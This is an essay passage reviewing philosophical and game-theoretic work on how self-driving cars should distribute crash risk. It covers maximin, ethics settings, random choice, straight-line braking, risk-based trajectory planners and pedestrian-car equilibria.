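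A defender of maximin can still make a case for the pedestrian by comparing people one at a time. He would bear a 0.9 risk if the car held course, while nobody would bear more than 0.6 if it swerved. The three smaller risks add up to 1.8, but no single person faces that total. Contissa and colleagues find this reasoning more attractive for injuries. In their example, holding course is certain to take away the use of a pedestrian's legs, a harm they value at 0.6 of a life, while swerving is certain to take away the use of one leg from each of three passers-by, a harm they value at 0.3 each. Holding course again does less total harm, 0.6 against 0.9. Yet they think one could argue for swerving on grounds of equality, since it avoids leaving one person much worse off than everyone else.

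The veil of ignorance may be a less neutral way to settle this dispute than either side hopes. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes an experiment on self-driving car dilemmas with one condition based on Rawls and another based on Harsanyi. Reasoning behind the veil affected people's moral judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information.

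### Claims of different strength

Maximin considers only how much danger each person faces. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) also want software to respond to what the public expects, as they explain in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the collision would be for that person. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that kind of road user. The car never adds up people's claims. A moral profile, chosen in advance, determines how it balances its passengers against everyone else.

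Evans and colleagues describe two such profiles. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked road user unless this would put its own passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this would put someone of higher rank at severe risk. The limit for "severe" is a change in speed during the collision of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for someone in a frontal crash.

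In one simulation, a self-driving car carrying a child and two adults can hit a young pedestrian, another car carrying a child and an elderly person, or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest and the self-driving car's own passengers lowest.

| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| **15 metres per second** | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| **7.5 metres per second** | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

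At the higher speed, the altruistic car could spare the pedestrian, a child, only through a crash that would be severe for its passengers, so it protects them. The egoistic car would severely injure the child if it protected its passengers, so it hits the wall. At the lower speed neither crash is severe, so the altruistic car spares the child and the egoistic car protects its passengers. A driver who chose "altruism" would probably be horrified that her car hits the child in the more dangerous case. The profiles make more sense as limits on how much harm one side must accept to spare the other than as descriptions of character, and anyone choosing between them would need to see this table first.

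The ranking in the example puts young and old pedestrians first, then young and old passengers, then adult pedestrians and finally adult passengers. Old age can therefore count twice, because an old person is more likely to be seriously injured and is also ranked above other adults. The German ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction by age, which would rule out this ranking. Evans and colleagues say that a ranking by type of road user, based on vulnerability, might still be acceptable.

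Taking vulnerability into account also has side effects. Evans and colleagues borrow a case from the transport researcher Noah Goodall in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider minimises the expected injury but punishes that rider for taking precautions, while hitting the other uses the car to punish someone for not wearing a helmet. Evans and colleagues suggest it may be wise to ignore helmets, even though helmets clearly affect the strength of a rider's claim to safety. Their theory can accommodate this answer or its opposite because it leaves people to choose both the ranking and the profile. It is therefore more useful for stating a moral view precisely than for deciding which view, or whose, a car should follow.

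### Cars without an ethics setting

Bracanović objects to any setting that prioritises one life over another, whoever chooses the setting. Against personal settings, he argues that a driver who has her car sacrifice other people treats them merely as means. He compares her to a castaway who kills and eats a sleeping companion to survive until rescue arrives. A customer who orders a pizza also uses the person who delivers it, but not merely as a means, because that person agrees to deliver it.

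The comparison fits one of Bracanović's examples, in which a car runs somebody over to stop itself from hitting a lorry. In most of the crashes under discussion, though, the pedestrian is simply in the way. Bracanović's simpler objection, that selfish settings are partial and likely to lead to more deaths, does not depend on the comparison.

Bracanović argues that by mandating a setting, the state would take life-and-death decisions away from individuals and would itself use people as means. In his view, a majority vote would not make this right, any more than a referendum settles the morality of capital punishment. He adds that even a committee that could freeze time during each crash to debate whom to save would wrong the victims if it did not consult them.

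Bracanović also argues against the mandatory setting on utilitarian grounds. Most utilitarians do not want doctors to kill a healthy man who has come in for routine tests, even to save five patients with his organs, because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović expects people to fear the roads in a similar way if everyone knew that any car might kill them to save a larger group. He thinks the fear would be worse if the software also considered health, profession or criminal record, since people would then worry about discrimination and secrecy as well.

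This argument needs evidence that people would be afraid. About 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year, according to World Health Organization figures that Evans and colleagues cite, and most of us still go out. Bracanović anticipates the reply that safer roads would reduce fear. He answers that the same reply could defend the survival lottery, and that he is comparing ideas, not predicting how people would feel. But a utilitarian objects to the lottery because of its actual effects. If cars with a mandatory setting made people safer without frightening them, that objection would not apply to the cars. Hübner and White's constraint might also calm people, since they would know where no car would aim at them.

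Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives. He recommends having no setting because he expects this to lead to fewer deaths than personal settings and to cause less moral damage than either personal or mandatory settings. Whether it would lead to fewer deaths depends on what the car does instead of choosing. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it kills the pedestrians in its path and spares the passenger in all three of the standard cases from Bonnefon and colleagues. In the two cases where the passenger could die, an egoistic car does the same. The two cars differ when staying in the lane endangers the passenger, for example because a truck is oncoming. The egoistic car may then swerve onto the pavement, while the car without a setting stays in its lane.

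A car without an ethics setting still distributes harm. Hübner and White write that the car "will react in some way", whether its programmers addressed the crash explicitly or left the result to the general design of its controls. A car that always brakes in its lane puts the risk on whoever is in front. If the car can steer but treats all collisions as equally bad, an irrelevant factor may determine which collision occurs. In Halder and colleagues' example, the next rule on the list concerned progress towards the destination.

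Bracanović can reply that a rule that compares people still differs morally from one that does not. The family of a woman killed by a car that simply braked would at least know that nobody had judged her life to be worth less than another, and that matters. But engineers can predict who will usually be in front of the car, and a government that approves the rule knows this too. They can't deny responsibility for the pattern of deaths just because no comparison between individuals produced it.

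### Random choice as a rule

Tossing a coin also avoids judging what people's lives are worth. Contissa and colleagues allow it when a car at the impartial setting would put equal numbers of people at risk either way, and Leben uses it for ties that maximin can't break. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, define an impartial choice as one that ignores the potential victims' personal characteristics. From this definition, a programmer knows what to disregard but not what the car should do, and so needs a second rule, such as a coin toss, to pick the action.

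Suppose a woman is in front of the car and a man would die if it swerved. Random choice gives each of them a 0.5 risk of death. Under a rule of inaction, the woman dies every time. Both rules are impartial, because neither depends on anyone's sex, but only random choice gives them equal chances. The car could also hold course in one crash and swerve in the next, alternating each time, or always swerve right.

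Choosing at random leads to more expected deaths than saving the larger group, as it did in the three-person crash. Rasmussen (2012), in *Should the probabilities count?*, notes that some philosophers nevertheless think fairness requires a coin toss or another lottery, because they reject adding up the people on each side. Others would save the larger group but justify doing so without adding up the people.

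Paulo and colleagues also describe a case in which an unrestricted lottery is foolish. A car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or hold course and kill both. A random choice among all three has a one-in-three chance of needlessly killing both, and inaction is certain to kill both. The sensible rule is to exclude holding course and choose randomly between the other two.

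In one study, 102 people were asked how to program a car that had to kill one of two people. In each dilemma, they could choose the victim or an impartial rule. They chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Their choices depended even more on who the two people were. They chose impartiality about 90% of the time between a man and a woman, but only 41% of the time between a child and an elderly person. The sample was small, and inaction would not be fair just because it was popular, but the result suggests that people who ask for equal treatment do not always mean equal chances.

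Software that ran a lottery would also have to make one draw per crash and stick to it, because if it drew again every tenth of a second, the car could steer towards one person and then the other. Investigators would need a record of the draw to check that the manufacturer had not rigged it.

Even a fair draw does not answer Hübner and White's objection. Harris's organ lottery was also random, and people did not find it more acceptable for that reason. If a car tosses a coin to decide whether to hit a woman in the road or a man on the pavement, it gives the man a 0.5 risk of death that he would not have faced if it had simply braked.

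## The case for managing everyday risk instead of crash choices

Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, also thinks the car should simply brake, but she bases this on physics rather than rights. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* she argues that the usual dilemma compares a controlled stop with a gamble, so stopping is nearly always better. If she is right, neither drivers nor states need an ethics setting for such crashes. Other critics of the dilemma think the important choices come earlier, in ordinary driving, when a car shifts small risks from one person to another.

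### Braking in a straight line

Davnall considers a well-maintained car that will hit something other than a vehicle whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. A rolling tyre can exert only a limited force on the road before it slides, and braking and steering both use up that force. A car that swerves must therefore brake less hard, so it hits the obstacle at a higher speed. If braking and steering together exceed the limit, the car skids and may spin, which exposes its passengers to a side impact. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact at 3% from the front and 25% from the side.

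Swerving could still be right if hitting what lies ahead would be far worse than hitting what lies to the side. Davnall replies that the car can't know whether it would be. Its sensors see a crowd from the side, so two visible people may hide a third. They can't measure frailty through clothing or find every bump in a verge. Pedestrians may jump back into the path of the swerve. Databases could supply some of the missing facts, but every car would have to constantly collect them about everyone.

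Suppose a car travelling at 54 km/h is 12 metres from a pedestrian, and its tyres allow a total acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it instead uses 60% of its grip to steer, 80% remains for braking rather than 40%, because the two forces act at right angles. The car then passes about 2.5 metres to the pedestrian's side at about 35 km/h, and anyone standing there would be hit much harder than the pedestrian would have been. Swerving reduces braking less than Davnall's account suggests, but Davnall is right that it raises the impact speed.

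Davnall's case is weaker on fast roads. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to move two metres sideways grows only in proportion to speed. With the same grip, a car at 36 km/h needs about 6 metres to stop and 7 to move aside. At 108 km/h it needs 56 metres to stop but only 21 to move aside, ignoring the time the steering takes to act and the need to straighten up afterwards. Goodall (2014) argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that combining braking with swerving is often more effective at highway speeds. If five people stand ahead and one stands to the side, tyre grip alone no longer determines whether the car should brake in a straight line or swerve. Davnall then has to rely on what the car can't know, which will change as sensors improve.

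She limits her firm conclusion to crashes involving one vehicle, which excludes the tunnel case. She accepts that if an oncoming truck leaves its lane, mounting a low kerb and then stopping may be safer. She also notes that if a tarpaulin blows into the road while a truck follows close behind, braking hard could cause a worse collision than driving over the tarpaulin. For such cases she claims only that an emergency stop is good enough to be worth considering.

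### Goodall's sum

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, gives the example of a car stopped at a red light, surrounded by other vehicles and unable to escape a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. He wants the car to treat such situations as risk problems and compare the expected harm of each path.

In an example that Goodall adapts, a bus drifts into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane but otherwise ends in a severe one. If the harm of a moderate crash is 4 and that of a severe crash is 10, squeezing past has a lower expected harm than hitting the bus only if the bus has more than a 60% chance of returning to its lane.

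Goodall considers the severity figures the morally hardest part, because someone has to put death, injury and damage on one scale. The same calculation applies long before a crash. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014), Goodall describes a car that must decide whether to expose its passengers to a small risk in order to protect other people from an equal or greater one.

### Keeping the conflict where it started

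Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, worked with researchers at the carmaker Ford on a proposal that avoids adding up harms across people. It starts from the duty of care, the legal duty of road users to act with reasonable care towards each other. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out three rules in order of rank:

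1. The car keeps its duty of care to all road users.
2. It actively avoids harm.
3. It follows the traffic code.

Suppose a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane. If the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the double yellow line to miss her, because avoiding harm outranks the traffic code. If another car is coming, it must not cross, however many people are on each side, because crossing would break its duty of care to that driver. It must still do everything else it physically can to avoid her. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes explains that the car tries to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else.

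The Ford proposal gives the man on the pavement much the same protection as Hübner and White's rights version, but it handles small risks better because it turns reasonable care into safety margins around other road users. It allows a swerve that leaves an oncoming car enough room, even if some risk remains, though engineers still have to decide how much room is enough.

Gerdes accepts that a mechanical failure, a fallen tree or a sinkhole can also cause a crash, in which case no other road user created the conflict. In a case by the philosopher Fiona Woollard, which Davnall quotes, a tree falls in front of a car carrying five passengers, with one pedestrian on the right-hand pavement and a crowd of schoolchildren on the left. The first rule keeps the car off both pavements, so it hits the tree. But if a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two pedestrians who have done nothing wrong,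 the principle of returning the conflict to its creator doesn't determine which one. The principle also leaves any risk the car can't remove with a small child who runs into the road, although she is hardly to blame.

### Small risks on every trip

Ordinary driving also distributes harm. Keeping further from a cycle lane reduces the risk to cyclists but makes a collision with oncoming traffic more likely. Braking harder protects whoever is in front but increases the risk of being hit from behind. Driving faster gets passengers home sooner but makes any collision worse. The software cannot avoid affecting these risks because, as Geisslinger and four colleagues pointed out in 2021, a planner has no initial setting and actively computes every path.

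*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent for adjusting a car's position within its lane. The car could move away from a truck on one side even if this took it closer to a small car on the other, making its own passengers safer and the people in the small car less safe. The patent would also let the car give vulnerable road users more room. One adjustment hardly matters, but many cars may repeat it, as the research institute bidt notes.

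Avoiding as many collisions as possible would not settle how to share these risks. Krügel's (2024) doctoral thesis, also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gives the example of road planners who replace junctions with roundabouts. Roundabouts have more collisions overall, but fewer serious ones because traffic moves more slowly. The planners accept more minor collisions to prevent deaths, and a car's software has to make similar trade-offs.

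### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, presents a planner that makes such trades explicit. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates every road user's risk, or expected harm, on each. It scores the harm itself from 0 to 1 using speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not age or gender.

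One of the planner's five principles works as a filter. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is out of bounds unless no better kind of path exists, so the car may have to stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. The other four principles form a weighted sum, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃:

risk cost = (w₁ × average risk) + (w₂ × average difference in risk) + (w₃ × worst harm) − (w₁ × responsibility discount)

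In normal driving the planner adds costs for discomfort and slow progress, then takes the path with the lowest total.

In this invented example, the car passes a cyclist while another car approaches. The risks are expected serious injuries per billion passes.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Close to the cyclist** | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.67 | 5.33 |
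| **Middle** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| **Far from the cyclist** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |

A car that protects only its passenger passes close to the cyclist. Minimising the average risk favours the middle path, and equalising the risks favours the far one. If the car adds the last two columns with equal weights, it takes the far path, which causes one more injury per billion passes than the middle path but makes the risks more equal. With a heavier weight on equality, a car using only these two principles could perversely choose risks of 3, 3 and 3 over risks of 1, 1 and 3, which would put two people in more danger and make nobody safer.

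The worst-harm term is a form of maximin that ignores probability. Since a harm can be close to 1 while most risks are tiny, this term could outweigh the others, so Geisslinger and colleagues raise it to a power. A harm of 0.5 raised to the tenth power, for example, is about 0.001. The exponent acts as a further weight, so principles with equal weights don't have equal influence.

The responsibility discount lowers the weight given to the risk to people who break traffic rules, but never to zero. Drivers of motor vehicles also bear a small share of responsibility, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software would often lack the facts needed to judge blame, which is also a problem for Kauppinen's view.

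The researchers ran the ethical planner, which used equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish versions put the car at similar risk, but the ethical one put other people at significantly lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced more danger than people in vehicles.

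The simulated crashes support this less clearly. The total harm to people outside the car was similar under the selfish and ethical versions, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The planner most clearly succeeded in lowering the risk figures it was built to lower. The researchers did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

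Kirchmair and Paulo criticise the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their objections: the planner takes some principles out of context, and the principles can conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from the car's viewpoint. A driver who has the car in her blind spot can't predict its next move, so a manoeuvre the planner rates as safe may be riskier for her than it estimates.

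Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore had their software estimate how well other road users could predict the car. They simulated 683 scenarios with three settings: an egoistic one that minimised the car's own risk, one that minimised the risk to others, and one that minimised an equal mix of both. Compared with the egoistic setting, the mixed one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one junction, the car turned in front of approaching traffic under the egoistic setting but waited under the other two.

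The purely altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk. Compared with the mixed setting, it put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer. A driver who chose it might therefore do little more to protect others. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles did not respond to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car's movements.

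### Where people would put the car

Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to place a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic scenes and moved the car left or right in 99 small steps. A collision was very unlikely, but it would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely, and moving the car closer to either road user raised the risk to that road user faster and faster.

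Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a collision more likely, and moved it further as the imbalance grew. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted trend puts the car about 11 steps from the middle when it was empty and about 8 when participants imagined themselves inside, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one occupant. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the car, so most participants probably knew they were accepting extra risk.

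This generosity may require little sacrifice. Suppose each side's risk doubles for every ten steps the car moves towards it. If the car moves five steps away from a car with five people and towards a car with one, its own passenger's risk rises by about 6% and expected deaths in the other two cars fall by about 18%. A person might accept that trade and still refuse to die for five strangers. The participants also faced no real risk, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money that people lose if their car crashes.

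Small probabilities alone don't seem to change how people choose between strangers' lives. In a study that Krügel reports in his thesis, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and one on the other. When each side had a 1% chance of an accident, 90% of participants chose to put the single worker at risk. That share fell steadily as the five became less likely to be hit, almost exactly as it had in a trolley version where the single person was certain to die if the trolley turned.

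### A selfish weight on every trip

The original Ethical Knob has no effect until a crash is unavoidable, so most drivers would never see it operate. In a planner that manages everyday risk, the same dial would affect every journey. If only total risk counts, an impartial car facing the risks in the cyclist table takes the middle path. If the passenger's life counts more than four times as much as anyone else's (a dial position above 0.8), the car passes close to the cyclist.

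Taking the close path instead of the middle one lowers the passenger's risk by only one in a billion per pass, or two in a million over a year with 2,000 passes. But if a country's cars made ten billion such passes a year and all switched from the middle path to the close one, 50 more cyclists and 20 fewer people in cars would be seriously injured each year. An investigator couldn't identify the cause from a single crash, since the car would have been in its lane and the cyclist might have been hit anyway. The investigator would have to compare passing distances over a very large number of trips.

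This makes it harder for a driver to give the informed consent that Millar wants. Someone who chooses a selfish setting probably imagines a tunnel or a mountain road, not thousands of slightly closer passes.

Regulators could limit the effect without banning the dial. A maximum acceptable risk of five injuries per billion passes for any one person would rule out the close path whenever the car had another valid path. The Ford proposal's safety margins could also rule it out. Drivers could then choose only among paths that were safe enough for everyone else, though a car with a selfish setting would still take whichever of those paths was best for its owner.

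### The choices that remain

A risk planner still has to act when every path is bad. If no valid path exists, the Munich planner ignores comfort and progress and compares the paths by risk cost alone. In an unavoidable crash, the weights that set the car's distance from cyclists therefore also help determine whom it hits. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a European Commission expert group that treats dilemmas as a limit case of risk management. This view is a good reason not to write a separate rule for crashes, but it doesn't settle the moral question of whom the car should harm.

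The planner doesn't supply its own weights either. Geisslinger and colleagues leave them open and want all road users to agree on them, while allowing that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones. Krügel warns that being able to measure a risk doesn't qualify engineers to decide whether it is acceptable. In a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair go further and insist that the public has to decide whom cars save, whether it wants to or not.

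Krügel and Uhl suggest training the software on the judgements of a representative sample, or on a popular vote. They argue that people judge safety distances more impartially beforehand than under pressure in traffic, and that a self-driving car can hold them to that earlier judgement. A dial that each owner could turn before setting off would weaken this commitment, because she would be choosing for her own trip, knowing that she was the passenger.

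## What equilibrium models say about who bears the harm

On a real road, other road users react to a self-driving car, unlike in the simulated tests of the risk planners. Some of them will be self-driving cars with their own settings. Who gets hurt then depends on how the settings combine, and a driver who changes hers may not affect the outcome.

### Two cars head-on

Suppose two self-driving cars with one passenger each meet head-on on a narrow road, too late to stop. Each car can hold course or swerve into the ditch on its own side. If both hold course, each passenger has a 0.9 risk of death. A passenger whose car swerves has a 0.3 risk, whatever the other car does. A car that holds course while the other swerves passes safely. The table shows these invented risks, with car A's passenger first.

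| | Car B holds course | Car B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A holds course** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Car A swerves** | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If both cars are selfish, A does best to swerve when B holds course (a risk of 0.3 rather than 0.9) and to hold course when B swerves (0 rather than 0.3). B is in the same position, so this is a game of chicken. It has two pure equilibria, in which neither car chooses at random. A swerves in one and B swerves in the other. The total risk is 0.3 either way, and the passenger in the swerving car bears all of it.

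Now suppose both cars are impartial and minimise the sum of the two risks. If B holds course, A compares 1.8 with 0.3 and swerves. If B swerves, A compares 0.3 with 0.6 and holds course. The two pure equilibria are the same as before. If each car adds up both passengers' weighted risks, the equilibria are the same at every position of the Ethical Knob above zero, so a driver who turns her dial from 0.99 down to 0.5 changes neither. This is because swerving is safer for both passengers when the other car holds course, and when the other car swerves, holding course is safer for the car's own passenger and adds no risk for the other.

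Fully altruistic cars behave differently. Each counts only the risk to the other car's passenger, so A swerves if B holds course. But if B swerves, B's passenger faces a 0.3 risk whatever A does, and A's setting ranks both manoeuvres equally. Both cars may therefore swerve, which is also an equilibrium and doubles the total risk to 0.6.

Something other than the settings has to determine which car swerves. If two selfish cars each choose at random, in equilibrium each holds course one time in three. Both then hold course in one encounter in nine, and the total risk averages 0.6. A traffic rule, such as one requiring the car going downhill to give way, would halve the total risk, as would a radio signal giving both cars the result of one coin toss. Neither needs much enforcement, because a car that disobeys while the other obeys raises its own passenger's risk. But the choice of rule greatly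 affects who bears the risk. With the shared coin toss, each passenger faces a 0.15 risk before the toss, while a rule that the lighter car gives way would put the whole 0.3 on people in light cars.

Requiring every car to minimise total harm does not remove the problem. Suppose A carries four passengers and B still carries one. Expected deaths are 0.3 if only B swerves and 1.2 if only A swerves. The cars may still end up with the second outcome, which is stable because neither car can reduce the total by changing its own action alone. If B swerved too, the total would rise to 1.5, and if A held course too, it would rise to 4.5. Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma concerned which settings people choose. Even if a state mandate solved that problem, the cars would still need a convention, perhaps that the fuller car holds course, or a way of deciding together.

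### When another car shapes the dilemma

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, define a dilemma for cases where the outcome also depends on what others do. An agent faces a dilemma between several outcomes if each of her actions guarantees one of them, whatever the others do, and no shorter list of outcomes would fit. Someone who must either kill Alice or kill Bob is in a dilemma between the two. She is not in that dilemma if she has a third action that kills one of them but leaves open which, because she can then avoid choosing. By this definition, a car that can decide by coin toss whom to kill is not in a dilemma, although somebody still dies.

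In the traffic example, four pedestrians are stranded on a four-lane road, and two self-driving cars, a and b, are coming at them too fast to stop. Each car can go left, straight or right. If car a goes right, it hits bus c, and if car b goes right, it hits bus d. The table lists who dies.

| | Car b goes left | Car b goes straight | Car b goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car a goes left** | The pedestrians | Passengers in both cars | Passengers in b, some on bus d |
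| **Car a goes straight** | Passengers in both cars | The pedestrians | Passengers in b, some on bus d |
| **Car a goes right** | Passengers in a, some on bus c | Passengers in a, some on bus c | Passengers in both cars, some on both buses |

If car a goes right, its own passengers and some people on bus c die. If it does anything else, the pedestrians die, the two cars collide, or car b hits bus d, and car a cannot determine which. An ethics setting that ranks passengers against pedestrians doesn't fit this choice well, because only one of car a's three manoeuvres has known victims.

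Naumov and Yew then limit how many of its own passengers car a may knowingly sacrifice. They take the idea from a Mercedes-Benz manager who said in 2016 that the company's cars would save the person in the car first. The company later retracted this, saying that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. With the limit at zero, car a never goes right. It may still go left, because going left makes a head-on collision possible but not certain.

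Car b has no such limit, but its dilemma changes too. Before, if car b stayed away from bus d, car a might have hit bus c, and the pedestrians would have lived. Now, if car b stays away, either the pedestrians die or the two cars collide. Car a's owner has made the people on bus c safer but removed one way the pedestrians could have survived, and car b's owner had no say in it.

If both cars have the limit and decide jointly, the result depends on what the limit covers. If it covers each car's action separately, the pair can still choose between killing the pedestrians and colliding head-on. If it covers the joint plan, it rules out a head-on collision, which would certainly kill the cars' passengers, so the pedestrians die. Communication helped the two cars on the narrow road, but here it helps the passengers and harms the pedestrians. Even without communication, if each car counts only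 its own passengers' lives, the pure equilibria are for both to go left or both to go straight. The pedestrians die in each, and they can't change the outcome because they have no move in the game.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Equilibrium models usually treat pedestrians as players too. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) models a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian who wants to cross and a car that would otherwise keep moving. With human drivers, pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. The small chance that the driver won't stop gives the driver an advantage without any need to threaten the pedestrian.

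A pedestrian knows that a cautious self-driving car is sober, obeys the law and brakes for anyone in its path, so she can safely step out whenever it has enough room to stop. In a game of chicken, a player gains an advantage by publicly committing not to give way, but the manufacturer has committed the car to giving way. Millard-Ball calls the result "pedestrian supremacy". He expects self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. In an article quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

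Passengers in this model lose time, not their lives, so a city could reasonably accept the delay. Millard-Ball mentions giving more streets to pedestrians as one response. The other is to keep traffic moving with fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement against jaywalking.

Some engineers would rather restore a little of the threat. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a controller that treats an approach as a series of small games, in each of which the car and the pedestrian both choose to go fast or slow. In equilibrium, each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but never certain to. The controller measures all outcomes in time, and in the test it treated a collision as being as bad as a 100-second delay.

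Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a real self-driving vehicle. When a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%, so the vehicle did not always have to wait. But the pedestrians behaved as though a collision would be only about as bad as losing three seconds, which is implausibly low for being run over. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the participants had to walk in tiny steps, and an operator on board could cut the power. Three people who forced emergency stops said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator. Soni and Fox suggest that the participants trusted the operator, and that they may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close approach more than an injury.

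If discomfort is enough to make people give way, a slow delivery vehicle could use this method without hurting anybody. At normal traffic speeds, the threat would have to be a real risk of injury, which an engineer would have chosen to impose on pedestrians to save passengers time.

### Cars that put outsiders or insiders first

In *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, Yoo and Slavkovik look for the threat in a mix of cars. Some cars put outsiders (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) first, and the rest put their own passengers first. The pedestrian knows the share of each type but cannot tell which type is approaching. This makes the interaction a Bayesian game, in which a player has to act on probabilities about whom she is facing.

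The pedestrian is about to cross illegally. She and the car each choose, at the same moment, whether to go or stop. The table gives her payoff first and the car's second.

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | a, b | c, d |
| **Pedestrian stops** | e, f | g, h |

The players rank the results as follows:

- Pedestrian: c > e = g > a. She most wants to cross while the car stops, and a collision is the worst result for her.
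- Outsider-first car: f > d = h > b. Driving on while she waits is best, and a collision is worst.
- Insider-first car: f > b > d = h. Driving on while she waits is again best, but stopping is worse than a collision.

Yoo and Slavkovik first analyse each type of car separately, assuming the pedestrian can recognise it. With an outsider-first car, the game is chicken, and either side may give way. An insider-first car's dominant strategy is to go, so the pedestrian stops. They also consider a car that always stops for anyone, in which case the pedestrian always goes, as Millard-Ball predicted.

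When she cannot recognise the type, let p be the share of outsider-first cars. In one equilibrium she stops and both types go. This exists at every value of p, because crossing in front of cars that all keep going would mean a collision. In the other pure equilibrium she goes, outsider-first cars stop and insider-first cars do not. Her expected payoff from crossing is then

p × c + (1 − p) × a = a + p(c − a)

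If she stops, she gets e. Crossing is therefore at least as good for her when

p ≥ (e − a) ÷ (c − a)

(One sentence in the paper swaps the payoffs a and c for the two types of car, but the formula is right.)

Suppose that crossing is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting 0 and a collision −10. The threshold share of cars that put outsiders first is then 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, the only equilibrium is for pedestrians to wait for every car, including those that would have stopped. At or above it, pedestrians crossing is also an equilibrium. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest that local expectations and culture may decide which of the two a place settles into. They advise policymakers to keep the share of cars that put outsiders first close to 100% but below it, so that a few assertive cars discourage pedestrians from exploiting the rest.

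In the second equilibrium, those few insider-first cars cause collisions that would not happen if every car put outsiders first. At p = 0.95, crossing has an expected payoff of 0.45, so pedestrians cross, and 50 in every 1,000 step in front of a car that doesn't stop. The insider-first cars deter nobody here, because pedestrians have already allowed for them and decided to take the risk. They deter people only in the first equilibrium, where pedestrians wait for all cars.

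The threshold also depends heavily on how bad a collision is. If being hit is a million times as bad as crossing is good, pedestrians will cross only if no more than about one car in a million puts insiders first. Yoo and Slavkovik recommend lowering the threshold, for example through street design that makes collisions less harmful to pedestrians. If that raised a from −10 to −1, the threshold would fall to one half. Pedestrians might then cross when as many as half of the cars would not stop, so collisions would be milder but there could be many more of them.

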